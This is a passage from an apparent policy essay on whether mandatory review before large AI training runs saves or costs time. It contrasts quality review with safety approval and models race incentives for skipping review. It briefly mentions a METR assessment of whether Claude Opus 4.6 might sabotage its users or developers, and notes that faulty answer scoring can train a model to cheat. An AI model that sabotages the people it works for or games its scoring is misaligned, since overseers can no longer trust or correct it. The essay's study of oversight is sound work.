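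DORA still sees a role for senior approval in decisions that trade speed against business risk, and it criticises companies for treating all changes alike. Launching a run that costs over $100 million fits that description much better than editing a web page. The evidence against required approval also concerns distant boards rather than reviewers who know the work, so a sign-off rule could name an experienced engineer from a neighbouring team.

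But rarity also counts against the speed argument, because teams already prepare carefully for rare, expensive events. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They said that bugs waste little time in large experiments, because teams usually find them by running the experiment at a smaller scale first. That suggests a low p for coding errors. The researchers were less confident about experiments based on a misguided question. One thought that avoiding such mistakes, along with other subtle bugs, would make research significantly more efficient.

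One interviewee also said that experiments were already queuing for chips. Where that is still true, a review leaves few chips idle, because other experiments can use them. The interviews can't establish how common this is today, because they covered only five people from the researchers' own network and took place before agents did much of the work.

### Would companies do the review anyway?

Companies would presumably choose to do any review that saves them time, even without a rule. A rule would then add only the reviews that cause delay, so anyone who argues that a rule would speed up work has to explain why companies would skip reviews that help them.

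The simplest explanation is deadline pressure. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that a company able to oversee its AI research may still not do so, because of cost or negligence, and that time pressure can make people careless. A study by He and colleagues found that people reviewed less as output rose towards a public target, which fits this explanation, but its results don't suggest carelessness. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. By those measures, the company didn't need the reviews it skipped.

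The measures are crude because they miss outages, hidden defects and code that becomes hard to maintain. Faros found that as AI use grew, 31% more changes were merged without review and incidents per change more than tripled, but this doesn't show that the missing reviews caused the incidents. For training runs, the closest example of skipped checks is Meta's Behemoth model. Analysts believe that the team included changes without testing each one's contribution, although those tests would have cost far less than the run.

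Competition gives a company a more calculated reason to skip reviews. Suppose two companies are ready to start equally long runs on the same day, with the same numbers as in the example. Each plan independently has a 20% chance of being faulty, and only one company reviews its plan. The other company finishes first whenever its own plan is sound, which happens 80% of the time. It also finishes first if both plans are faulty and the reviewer misses the fault. In total, it finishes first about 82% of the time, even though it is about six hours slower on average.

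Even if half of all plans were faulty, the company without a review would win 65% of the time, despite being five and a half days slower on average. It would lose infrequently but by wide margins, which raise its average time but don't affect how often it wins. Each company can improve its chance of winning by skipping review, so neither would choose to review alone, but a rule requiring both to review would make both faster on average.

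This argument depends on a few days being enough to decide the race. Companies that release many models over several years care more about average speed, because one disastrous run can wipe out the time saved by skipping many reviews. They also lose customers if they release a bad model, however early. The argument is most convincing for a company that believes a single successor model will settle the competition.

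Managers may also underrate losses they rarely see, though in this example the benefit of review is hardest to notice when it is smallest. If 20% of plans are faulty, a company that starts six large runs a year has a 61% chance of going the whole year without its reviewer catching a serious fault, but cancelling the reviews would lose it only about six hours per run. If half the plans are faulty, the chance of such a year falls to 26%, and cancelling the reviews would lose the company over five days per run.

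A company can, however, lose time to silent faults for years without noticing. People are also poor judges of how fast they work, as METR found when it compared developers' estimates with measured times. But a government usually knows even less than the company about how often plans are faulty or how long a bad run takes to repair, so it might do better to require records of what reviewers caught and missed. Chan and colleagues propose that companies look back at how well their oversight worked, though they rank this among the most laborious of their suggested measurements.

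A third possible reason is that other people bear some of the harm from a faulty model. If the model gives harmful advice or damages its users' systems, the company may pay for only part of the harm and so review too little. This is a good reason for a rule, but the rule would benefit the people who avoid the harm and wouldn't make the successor model arrive sooner.

A required review may also catch fewer errors than one the team wants, because a team that needs a signature has a reason to hide the weak parts of its plan rather than point them out. If this halved the catch rate in the example from 40% to 20%, the review would save an average of 1.7 days per plan, less than the 3 days it takes. On the other hand, an independent reviewer could refuse a plan that everyone on the team is too invested in to criticise. The effect depends largely on whether the rule gives the reviewer time, access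 and protection, or only a form to sign. If a company simply names the engineer who already reviews its runs, the rule will take almost no extra time and save almost none.

### Safety approval and quality review

So far, "review" has meant looking for faults that would waste time. Most supporters of sign-off instead want a reviewer to check whether the run is safe.

| | Quality review | Safety approval |
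|---|---|---|
| Main question | Will the run work, and is it worth the compute? | Could the run or the resulting model cause serious harm? |
| Suitable reviewer | A colleague who knows the training software | Someone independent of the team, possibly outside the company |
| Main evidence | Small-scale tests, code, data and expected loss | Tests of dangerous abilities, monitoring records, safeguards and security |
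| Reason to refuse | A serious fault | Unacceptable risk, even if the plan has no fault |

A plan can pass a quality review and fail a safety review, or the reverse. A technically flawless plan might produce a model that can help people build weapons, while a plan with a badly chosen learning rate might waste a month and harm nobody. If a safety reviewer stops a technically sound but dangerous run, the formula counts it as a false rejection, even though the rule exists to stop such runs. An f measured from quality reviews is therefore a poor guide to how often safety approval would stop work.

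METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what safety evidence looks like. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, one report on the risks of automated research relied on internal tests of AI research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the models. METR (2026) found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey's small sample and coarse questions provided little evidence about the overall risk. A reviewer looking for a bug in a training plan would probably not have asked for the survey.

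METR (2026) separately reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. It had access to an unredacted version and found the evidence generally clear. It published the review on 12 March, a month after the date of the version it examined. Neither review was an approval to train, because METR was assessing the risks of existing models, but both suggest that a thorough outside assessment takes weeks. In the example, a reviewer who caught 40% of faults would save an average of only 17 days even if every plan were faulty, so a month-long safety approval could never save as much time by catching bugs as it added in delay.

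A single review can sometimes catch both research errors and safety problems. If test data leaks into training, the company will overrate its new method, and safety researchers may misjudge what the model can do. A flaw in the scoring of a model's answers can waste computing time and train the model to cheat. Research and safety reviewers also both need to know who is watching the run, what would make the team stop it, and whether anyone has tested the checkpoints.

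A quality review adds almost no delay if it runs at the same time as a safety approval that would hold up the run anyway. With D at zero and the example's other numbers unchanged, including the false rejections, the quality review saves time once about 1.4% of plans are faulty, compared with 19% if the full 3-day delay is counted against it. The savings can then offset part of the time that the safety approval takes. But the company needs to make sure that the engineer looking for bugs doesn't replace someone independent enough to refuse a dangerous run.

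### When faster is worse

Some supporters of sign-off want AI development to slow down, so for them it is a drawback if review makes the successor model arrive sooner. Anthropic itself says that an effective slowdown, to allow more time to deal with the implications of AI development, would likely be good. Chan and colleagues are unsure whether faster progress would be beneficial overall. Safety may be harder to measure than ability, and therefore harder for AI to improve. Governments and workers may also need years to adapt, however quickly the models advance.

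People who want faster research and people who want to delay it could support the same approval rule but disagree about how to apply it. The first group would want a colleague to read the plan within a day, preferably while the chips are running other work. The second might prefer a month-long outside assessment and see no reason to hire more reviewers when a queue forms. Arguing that review saves time may persuade companies that would otherwise resist approval, but it also gives them a reason to shorten or drop the review whenever it stops doing so.

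Wanting slower AI development is a poor reason to leave faults in training plans. A failed run delays a company at an unplanned time and by an unpredictable amount, and the company may learn nothing about safety from it. A fault might also produce a model that behaves unexpectedly. A limit on training compute, or a pause that several developers agree to and can verify, would slow development more predictably.
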